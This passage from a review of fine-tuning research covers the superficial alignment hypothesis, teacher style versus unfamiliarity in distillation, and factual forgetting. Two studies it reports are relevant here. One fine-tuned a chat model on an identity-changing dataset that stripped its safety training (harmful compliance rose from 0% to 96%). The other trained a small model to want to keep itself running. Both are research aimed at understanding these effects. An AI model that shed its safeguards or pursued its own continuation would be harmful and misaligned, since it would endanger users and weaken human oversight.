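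Uniform data can also look better than they are if the test has the same style as the training set. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions with one style pattern improved its answers to test instructions with that pattern, but generally made it worse at following instructions in other styles. LIMA and SCAR made the answers uniform rather than the instructions, but training on assistant-style answers still gives a model an obvious advantage when it is compared with other assistants.

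### More than a format

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether fine-tuning teaches anything besides format. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, such as mathematics or coding. Performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each curve. A model that was only learning a format should have stopped improving early.

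The mathematics data were very uniform, with every solution written as a chain of smaller questions and answers, followed by a separator and the final result. GPT-4o classified the mistakes the Llama 3 models made after different amounts of training. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the models trained on more of the 7,500 examples. The models learned the style first, then continued to learn from the content. Their reasoning should not have improved if a shared style prevented a model from learning anything else.

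Raghavendra and colleagues also compared LIMA with task-specific data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA or 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both versions on new problems. The LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in only 0.24%. This is a serious problem for the evidence behind the hypothesis, since LIMA's main results were preferences. On factual questions that needed several steps, however, GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model, which was also more accurate.

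A further experiment tested whether fine-tuning can teach new facts. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended and turned them into questions and answers in a fixed format. After training on these, the base model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 8% to 65%. The model could have memorised the answers, so the researchers also asked questions that required a further step. For instance, a model that had learned who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify was asked to name that artist's father. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%.

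A version that the researchers had first trained to answer in several steps improved from 27% to 55%. They conclude that this preparation helps a model absorb new knowledge, but the prepared model's gain of 28 points was only slightly larger than the base model's 25, so most of its advantage existed before it saw the news. Uniform data taught both models some facts that they could use in new questions. The researchers did not measure what the models forgot, and they name the loss of other abilities as an open question.

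### How much of alignment is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part directly. They started with the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B and kept every layer fixed except the last, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They then trained a correction to that layer to reproduce the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version:

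$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $W$ is the original output layer and $\Delta W$ is the correction. The correction can change which word the model outputs in a given state, but not the computation that leads to that state.

| Model | Mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base with correction | 14.0% | 66% |
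| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base with correction | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% |

By the paper's averages, the correction recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It matched the chat model almost perfectly for about the first ten tokens, but less well after that.

One question asked for the total cost of some pastries. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. The corrected model set out sensible steps, but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894. The chat model used similar steps and got the right answer, 694. A good format helped the corrected model use abilities it already had, but didn't give it the chat model's accuracy in arithmetic.

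In the same paper, Chen and colleagues directly tested whether knowledge survives fine-tuning, which is rarely done. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a dataset known to break its safety training by changing the model's identity. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0% to 96%, while its MMLU score went from 46.5% to 46.6%. Fine-tuning can evidently transform a model's behaviour without measurably lowering its score on a multiple-choice test, though this result comes from only one narrow dataset.

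Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They define the complexity of a task $T$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

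The program can include a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of LoRA weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

No one can compute the exact minimum program length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For OLMo3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Before adaptation, none of the three models tested scored above 29.6%.

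Under this definition, the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because a short program can reach a good score even if the best possible score requires much more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to equating superficial knowledge with the output layer. In their tests, training only that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores.

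The smallest model, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, had less favourable results. Its pretrained version needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, compared with about 600 kilobytes for OLMo3 7B. The models had different pretraining, so size may not explain the difference.

Task complexity measures how much information a model needs to gain, not how much it might lose. A program that sets every weight to zero would be very short and would destroy everything the model knew. So even if adapting a model takes only a few hundred bytes, the usual method of updating billions of weights over thousands of steps could still do a lot of damage. The measure also rates skills as less complex than facts, because the program has to contain any new fact the model can't work out.

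### Knowledge tied to a format

If alignment teaches a model to use a narrow set of formats, the model might struggle when it can't use them. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking 40 ordinary requests and adding small restrictions, such as not using commas, bullet points or the word "the". Judge models then compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one from the same model.

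All seven instruction-tuned models gave much less comprehensive answers under the restrictions, with average losses of 14% to 48% depending on the model and the judge. In one example, banning commas cut an answer by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 685 tokens to 297. In a sample from three of the models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals. Even telling Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to leave out conversational openings such as "Certainly!" reduced its average answer from 448 words to 113.

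The models still contained the facts, since the same models gave them when unrestricted. The researchers also had the models write freely first and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The table shows the length of the rewritten answer as a percentage of the unrestricted one.

| Model | Restricted from the start | Written freely, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49% | 96% |
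| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral could write long answers under the restrictions once the content was in their context. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the collapse a failure of planning. As evidence, they show that much of the variation in answer length could be predicted from the model's internal state before it wrote the first word.

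The restrictions had no consistent effect on the base versions of three of the models. GPT-4o judged Llama's answers 8% less comprehensive under the restrictions and Mistral's 11% less, but Qwen's 7% more. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning creates the fragility by making a model's abilities depend on narrow templates.

The base models' scores also had less room to fall. GPT-4o rated their unrestricted answers about 6 out of 10 for comprehensiveness, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models. Under restrictions, the tuned Llama and Mistral models still scored slightly higher than their unrestricted base versions, although these ratings come from separate comparisons. Tuned Qwen scored 4.7, well below its base version's 5.8. The restrictions may therefore have removed most of what tuning added to Llama and Mistral without making them worse than their base versions, while Qwen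 does seem to have ended up worse.

The study also doesn't show that uniform training data caused the problem, because the researchers didn't vary the data. Developers often follow fine-tuning with further training on human preferences, which could also narrow a model's style. A better test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same content, written in a single style for some copies and in several styles for others, and then ban commas. The problem also isn't limited to small models, since Llama-3.3-70B lost 35%, more than the 8B model's 26%.

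The study also casts doubt on grading answers one at a time, a common way of measuring quality. The measured drop in quality for Llama's restricted answers averaged only 3.5% when a judge model graded each answer alone, but was 23.4% when it graded both answers together. Zhou and colleagues graded single answers in their 7B experiments, so they could have missed a similar loss of detail.

This fragility is one way the superficial alignment hypothesis and the degradation claim could both be true. A model can get nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, learn little more than a format from fine-tuning, and then give fewer facts whenever a prompt rules out that format. The two would conflict only if the hypothesis also included the claim that fine-tuning never damages or hides what a model knows, and none of these tests establishes that.

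The success of uniform data rules out the broad form of the style explanation, that making answers more alike always makes the resulting model worse. A narrower form is still possible, that long training on tens of thousands of answers from one teacher harms a small model's recall of facts. LIMA used too little data to test this, and SCAR's controlled comparisons measured coding and preference rather than factual recall.

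## Uniform style or unfamiliar style

In most of the cases so far where uniform text harmed a model, the text was also unlike anything the model would have written. ChatGPT's essays, biomedical abstracts and one-word answers each had a single style that differed from the student model's own. The main alternative to the uniformity explanation is that only this unfamiliarity matters. On this view, the harm grows with the distance between the data's style and the student's, regardless of how many styles the data contain.

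The gradient argument already points that way, since even perfectly uniform data exert hardly any pull if the model expects their style.

### A test that separates the two accounts

When a model trains on its own answers to thousands of questions, the data have a single style, just as a teacher's answers would, but the style is already familiar to the model. Answers from many different people vary in style and are unfamiliar to it.

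| Author of the training answers | Uniform | Familiar | Harm if uniformity matters | Harm if unfamiliarity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One outside model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many people | No | No | No | Yes |

There is a mathematical reason to expect little harm from a student's own answers. Suppose the student draws each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that it gives to that answer. The average gradient of the log probability at the start of training is then

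$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Each answer pushes the model towards itself, but on average the pushes cancel, however alike the answers are in style.

The cancellation is exact only on average and only at the first step. If a developer keeps only the correct answers, training still pushes the model towards whatever those answers have in common. Training repeatedly on a limited set of answers also teaches the model to memorise them.

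### Keeping the teacher's reasoning and the student's style

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* tries to change the style of a teacher's text without losing its content. It starts by writing the training loss as two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{capability}} + L_{\text{style}}$$

The capability part of the loss covers the tokens that solve the task, and the style part covers those used for transitions and commentary. The loss can always be split this way because it is a sum over tokens. The substantive claim is that the style part is hard to reduce when the student model already has its own reasoning style, and that training to reduce it interferes with the capability part.

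The paper's method, TESSY, therefore takes style tokens from the student and substance tokens from the teacher. The student begins, typically with a phrase like "Okay, let's see", and writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the text turns from style to substance and discards everything after that point. The teacher continues from there, again for up to 20 tokens, until another classifier finds a return to style. If a classifier finds no boundary, the same model continues. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer. In one example about deleting palindromes from a string, the student writes "Alternatively, here's an idea" and the teacher writes the formula that follows.

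The student was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, already trained to write out long working before it answers. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained the student on 80,000 programming examples for up to nine passes. OJBench contains competition programming problems, GPQA-Diamond graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Author of the training text | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
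|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.75 | 60.16 | 76.67 |
| Teacher | 8.73 | 55.81 | 76.88 |
| Teacher for half the examples, student for half | 11.85 | 57.39 | 75.21 |
| Teacher and student in alternation (TESSY) | 25.43 | 59.34 | 80.42 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 18.32 | 60.61 | 75.42 |
| Student, after seeing a teacher's answer | 14.22 | 60.61 | 71.98 |

Training on the teacher's text more than halved the OJBench score. Training on the student's own best attempts, which were also uniform in style, barely changed any of the three scores. Both results fit the unfamiliarity account. TESSY raised the OJBench score well above its starting point, even though the teacher still wrote about 78% of the tokens.

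TESSY also helped more when the teacher was more distant from the student. It beat plain teacher text by 1.07 points with Qwen3-235B, which is from the student's own family, by 3.45 points with DeepSeek-R1, and by about 17 points with GPT-OSS-120B. Each teacher's text came from a single model, so uniformity doesn't explain the differences.

The effect of the data also depended on the student model. The same GPT-OSS text that damaged Qwen3-8B improved Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without later reasoning training. However, a base model has less programming skill to lose, so this result would be unsurprising under either account.

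TESSY changes more than the connecting phrases, which makes its result harder to interpret. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, TESSY's texts scored 10.99 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS's own answers, apparently because the student's habits made the reasoning finish sooner. GPT-OSS scored slightly higher only when its limit was raised to 64,000. A student that copies GPT-OSS may therefore learn to reason for longer than the test's 40,000 tokens allow, which could explain some of the gap between 8.73 and 25.43.

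Short training runs may also exaggerate the harm. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training domain can fall at first and then recover with longer training. This explanation is less likely here because training ran for nine passes.

### When a model's own answers do harm

The unfamiliarity account does not easily explain one result in the TESSY experiments. In the condition the paper calls self-distillation, the student generated all the reasoning and the answers, yet its OJBench score fell from 18.75 to 14.22. However, the student was given a reference answer from the teacher before it generated them.

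Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, isolated the effect of seeing the answer. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, write two sets of 800 correct answers to mathematics problems, one unaided and the other with a full solution in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on each set.

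| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 92.19 |
| Written unaided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 90.93 |
| Written with a solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 65.52 |

The same author wrote both sets, and every answer was correct. The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. In a related comparison on 100 problems, words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", fell from an average of 182.5 per answer to 8.8 when the model was given the solution. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write with a confidence that made sense only when it had the solution.

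This makes the self-distillation result easier to explain. The guided answers come from the distribution $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $c$ is the solution, but at test time the student must answer from $p(y \mid x)$. An answer can be likely under one distribution and very unlikely under the other, so text the student wrote is familiar only if the student would also have written it from the prompt alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the expressions of doubt matter in themselves, because the guided answers were also one-sixth as long.

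The result also makes it harder to separate style from capability. TESSY's loss counts "wait" as style, but a model that writes "wait" often goes on to check a step. To that extent, the word is part of the reasoning, and removing it changes the content of the text.

Training a model to imitate outputs produced with the answer in view isn't always harmful. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) kept the text of a reference answer but changed the target at each token. The student learned to match the probabilities that the same model assigns when it can see the reference answer, which leaves room for other reasonable wordings. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved accuracy on the new task and usually reduced the drop in scores on general benchmarks. The method doesn't train on new, shortened reasoning, which may be why it avoids the problem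 that Kim and colleagues found.

### The same answers in different words

A fairer test of style gives the student the same content from different writers. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came close to this when they tried to teach Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, either a concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep itself running. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial answers, and the researchers varied which model then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit.

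Before training, the student scored between 72.7% and 74.2% on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% with the animal-welfare data and 68.9% with the self-preservation data. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from a closely related series, gave 67.5% and 69.4%. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 gave scores between 57.1% and 60.4%.

A single model produced each set of rewrites, so the data were similarly uniform in every condition. The extra loss of around ten points occurred only with rewrites from the outside models, and the order of the results matched how improbable each set was under the student model. The rewriter's strength doesn't explain this, because the 27B model's rewrites did no more damage than the 4B student's own.

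But even training on the student's own rewrites lowered its score by several points, so unfamiliar wording isn't the whole cause. GPT-4.1's rewrites also taught both traits more strongly, so the student may have kept more of its ability with its own rewrites partly because it learned less from them. De la Fuente and Conmy call the comparison between teachers observational, since the teacher's identity and its distance from the student change together.

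In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had earlier tried to vary familiarity while keeping the author the same. They had GPT-4 answer a set of questions and paraphrase its answers, then sorted the versions by their perplexity for the student. Mistral 7B scored 59.7% on school mathematics after training on the more predictable versions and 54.7% after training on the less predictable ones. The scores were 30.1% and 23.1% for algebra, and 72.2% and 70.2% for commonsense questions. The two sets were supposed to have the same meaning, but the less predictable paraphrases may also have been more varied in style, so the comparison doesn't control for uniformity.

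The same paper comes closest to testing data that are varied but unfamiliar. People wrote the explanations in a dataset of commonsense questions, and Mistral predicted them poorly, with a perplexity of 51.3 compared with 6.35 for GPT-4's explanations. After training on the human explanations, Mistral scored 25.8% on school mathematics, which the training didn't cover, compared with 46.2% after training on GPT-4's. The gap was larger for Llama 2 13B, which scored 13.2% and 37.9%.

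If uniformity were the main cause of harm, the human explanations should have done less damage than GPT-4's. But they were less than half as long, and a model trained on short explanations may skip steps in mathematics. Ren and colleagues didn't measure how varied either set was.

A familiar style doesn't compensate for poor content. When Mistral trained only on its own correct answers to the commonsense questions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when it trained on human explanations. The filter checked only whether an answer chose the right option, and many of the answers had reached it through faulty reasoning.

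### What counts as unfamiliar

These experiments suggest perplexity as a measure of distance. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a relationship that looks very regular. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, solve about 34,000 mathematics problems, then prepared other solutions to the same problems. A separate reward model, trained to judge solutions, rated each dataset.

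| Training solutions | Reward rating | Perplexity for the student | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own correct solutions | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 | 22.74 |
| Student's solutions, corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 | 19.60 |
| Solutions from an existing dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28 | 16.72 |
| GPT-5.2's own solutions | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02 | 23.26 |

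The student's solutions had the lowest rating but gave the best result under dynamic fine-tuning, 37.06 compared with 30.02 for GPT-5.2's solutions. Under ordinary fine-tuning, which most of the other studies use, GPT-5.2's did very slightly better.

The training method could have produced much of the gap. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token, so a token at 1% gets a hundredth of its usual weight and one at 90% keeps nearly all of it. The student therefore learns least from the text it finds least familiar. The gap was also only 1.8 points when the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00002 at the same batch size.

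Another experiment in the paper is better evidence about style. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to correct the student's solutions again while imitating the student's writing style. Accuracy rose from 34.06 to 38.21. GPT-5.2's ordinary corrections had replaced the student's loosely spaced equations and connecting words with dense notation, so part of what the imitation restored was probably just layout. Perplexity fell only slightly, from 1.85 to 1.78. A larger Qwen model with the same instructions reached an accuracy of 39.12.

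De la Fuente and Conmy were following up another group of experiments from 2026, in which researchers trained a range of students on other models' answers to general chat requests. Several of the students had far more than 15 billion parameters. After training, some students did much worse on long mathematics problems, but the perplexity of the answers only weakly predicted which ones. Lists of three-digit numbers from one of the teachers had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less damage.

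The same researchers also told student models to talk like pirates, then trained them on the resulting answers without that instruction. These answers were extremely uniform in style and very unexpected under an ordinary prompt, yet training on them did little or no harm, except on an instruction-following test that penalises such mannerisms.

The pirate result is evidence that a uniform style isn't enough to damage a model's reasoning, and it shows that an unfamiliar tone isn't enough either. The researchers' explanation is that training on another model's answers moves the student to a way of working it hasn't practiced. For instance, Qwen models usually set out mathematics with headings and typeset equations, but they stopped doing so after training on the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on a pirate voice presumably doesn't change those habits.

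The student's recovery supports this explanation. Further training on a small number of general chat answers that it had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance, although those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests.

Unfamiliar text can also be useful, because a student learns little from text it could have written itself. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned five base models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems from each of 11 teachers, for a total of 55 teacher-student pairs. Each training set came from a single teacher, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's final score ranged from 35.2 to 52.0 depending on the teacher.

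Neither the size nor the skill of the teacher predicted the outcome well. DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the 11 teachers, was a worse teacher for the Qwen student than Qwen-3-8B. The two GPT-OSS models, from a distant family, gave poor results with most students. The figures below cover six of the Qwen student's teachers. Surprisal is the average loss per token before training, so it rises and falls with perplexity.

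| Teacher | Surprisal | Rank–surprisal ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

The best teacher was neither the most predictable nor the least. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a ratio that takes account of each token's rank among the student's predictions:

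$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of about 0.9, which is its rank divided by its surprisal of 2.3. One with a probability of 0.1% that ranks 200th has a ratio of about 29. A nearly certain token, at 90%, has a ratio of 9.5 because its surprisal is only about 0.1, and the student learns almost nothing from it. The measure favours text that the student wouldn't have chosen but ranked near the top. Across the five students, its average rank correlation with performance after training was 0.86.

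These students were all base models. The study shows that the choice of author matters a great deal when uniformity is constant, but it measured what the students gained, not what fine-tuning made them forget.

### Factual knowledge

Nearly all the evidence for the unfamiliarity account concerns reasoning. OJBench tests programming, and the experiments by Kim, Qian, Yang and their colleagues tested mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2026) extends the account to other domains, finding that training on a model's own outputs is what allows gains in mathematics to carry over to them. It also finds that supervised training on outside text causes much larger shifts in the model's outputs and internal representations, but these shifts don't show that the model has lost facts.

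GPQA requires both scientific knowledge and long reasoning, so a lower score could come from a decline in either. In a related experiment on the larger model Qwen3-32B, de la Fuente and Conmy found that training on another model's text reduced the share of GPQA questions with a readable final answer from about 98% to 71%. The fine-tuned model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish. Some of the drop therefore came from questions the model failed to answer, and the rest could still come from worse reasoning rather than lost knowledge.

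The harm mostly disappears on MMLU, which requires no written reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy used 400 MMLU questions and found no clear difference between training on the student's rewrites and training on GPT-4.1's. The students trained on other models' chat answers also mostly kept their MMLU scores. But those tests used only 200 questions each. The standard error is almost three points at a score near 80%, so the tests could easily miss a small loss of knowledge.

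*Cortex* (2026) reports a much larger effect with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers were training new information into the model's weights. When they replaced the model's own answers in the training data with answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B's MMLU accuracy fell from 75.8% to 15.9%, and the rate at which it learned the new information fell from 89.5% to 21.4%.

This is a large effect of authorship on a knowledge test, but lost knowledge alone can't explain a score as low as 15.9%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed at random would score about 25%. At least part of the drop must come from unusable answers or a systematic error in choosing among the options.

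Training a model on its own text seems fairly safe for MMLU, though not for every ability. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) had models write with no question or instruction, then trained them on the result for up to 40 passes. A LLaMA model made modest gains on MMLU and similar tests but became substantially worse at programming. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at programming and mathematics for a time. Such text can cover any subject in any style the model knows, so it is familiar but not especially uniform.

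Few of these studies test factual recall directly. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) does, using a 35-billion-parameter student trained to reason about long documents. The student's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 20.9% to 18.7% with a teacher from its own Qwen family and to 19.7% with GLM-5.2, from another developer. Under the unfamiliarity account, the GLM-trained student should have lost more, but a one-point difference is weak evidence. In instruction-following, the GLM-trained student did worse than the Qwen-trained one on all five tests, as the account predicts.

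The imitation experiments on LLaMA are a bigger difficulty. ChatGPT wrote both the long conversations that lowered LLaMA's Natural Questions score and the short question-answer pairs that raised it, so the harm can't have come from an outside author alone. An answer of two or three words leaves little room for an author's style and also matches the format of the test. A useful control would have LLaMA write its own long answers to the same requests, then fine-tune it on those and retest it. If its score still fell from 17 to about 10, the cause would be the long format and not ChatGPT's way of writing.

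## Whether the knowledge is erased or only hard to reach

LLaMA 7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 17 to 10, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the model lost any facts. Neural networks can lose old abilities very quickly when they train on something new, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so an update that improves its answers to new examples also changes its answers to old questions, and the new data contain nothing to correct those changes. But a lower score has three possible explanations, and each implies something different about how to get the old answers back.

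| What has happened | What should bring the score back |
|---|---|
| The fact is gone from the weights | Only training on that fact again |
| The fact is in the weights, but the usual prompt no longer calls it up | A different prompt, the first words of a correct answer, or brief retraining on unrelated material |
| The model gives the right answer in a form that the test rejects | Another answer format, or marking that accepts any correct wording |

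Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from the model's internal states, or they can edit those states and see whether the old answers return.

These tests show more reliably that knowledge has survived than that it is gone, because a test that fails to recover it may just be too weak. In one example, from *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 579 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, about eight times each, and then briefly on everyday instructions at a high learning rate. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 95.4% to 59.3%, even with its reasoning section already opened for it. A comparison model trained on many more solutions, once each, lost no accuracy.

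Adding the word "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped early closed only 41% of the gap. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this meant the model had lost the skill. But five training updates on other mathematics problems then closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on general chat answers, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, did equally well.

In Sheikh's experiment, the damage came from repeating identical texts, not from their uniform style. A third model went through the same 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. The base model had written all of these solutions too, so they were about as uniform in style, yet the third model kept its accuracy.

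A closed-book test can also miss knowledge in an undamaged model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that the strongest models tested failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

### New facts as a cause of forgetting

The best-controlled studies of factual forgetting compare known and unknown facts in the same format, as Ye and colleagues did. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, and collected its most probable answer and further sampled answers to each prompt. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. Facts in between were "maybe known" or "weakly known".

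The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of short questions and answers, each drawn from one group. They tested it on other highly known facts at its best point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at the best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
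| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Fifty training passes over highly known facts did almost no harm, even though the data contained only short answers to templated questions. After fifty passes over unknown facts in the same format, the model scored about 40 points lower on the facts it had known best. The test also used that format, so a format mismatch can't explain the drop.

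Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the model's accuracy on the full test set during training:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. When half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its best to 38.8%. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown examples also worked.

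The harm spread to types of questions that were not in the training data, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They call these hallucinations factual forgetting because the model gives wrong answers to questions it used to get right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

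To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, and two more sets mixed names and codes. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places. Its similarity column is the cosine between the original model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities.

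| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made from pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on a million invented places lowered factual recall by 39 points when the places had realistic names, but by at most 4 points when they had random codes instead. The training text had the same rigid format in both cases, so a million examples in one format did little damage to recall when the new facts did not resemble the old ones.

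Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory in which each subject has an internal representation $k$, its key. Training on a new fact changes the score of a candidate answer $y$ to an old question by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece as well, because the model represents the two names similarly. This is the same kind of spillover as in Ren and Sutherland's formula.

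The random codes are also evidence against a general guessing habit, because they were just as unknown to the model as the realistic names. They don't quite rule it out, since a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code.

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the forgetting from about 15 points to 2. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for predictions that differed from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

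Kaplan and colleagues repeated these tests with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary synthetic dataset generated by one teacher model. The preference column shows how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers in a standard comparison.

| Training on Alpaca | Preference | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
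| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard training slightly lowered factual accuracy overall, after an early rise. The other two methods used the same uniform text but made the model a better assistant and raised its factual accuracy. A small model can evidently pick up much of a teacher's style without losing facts, although nobody measured style directly here.

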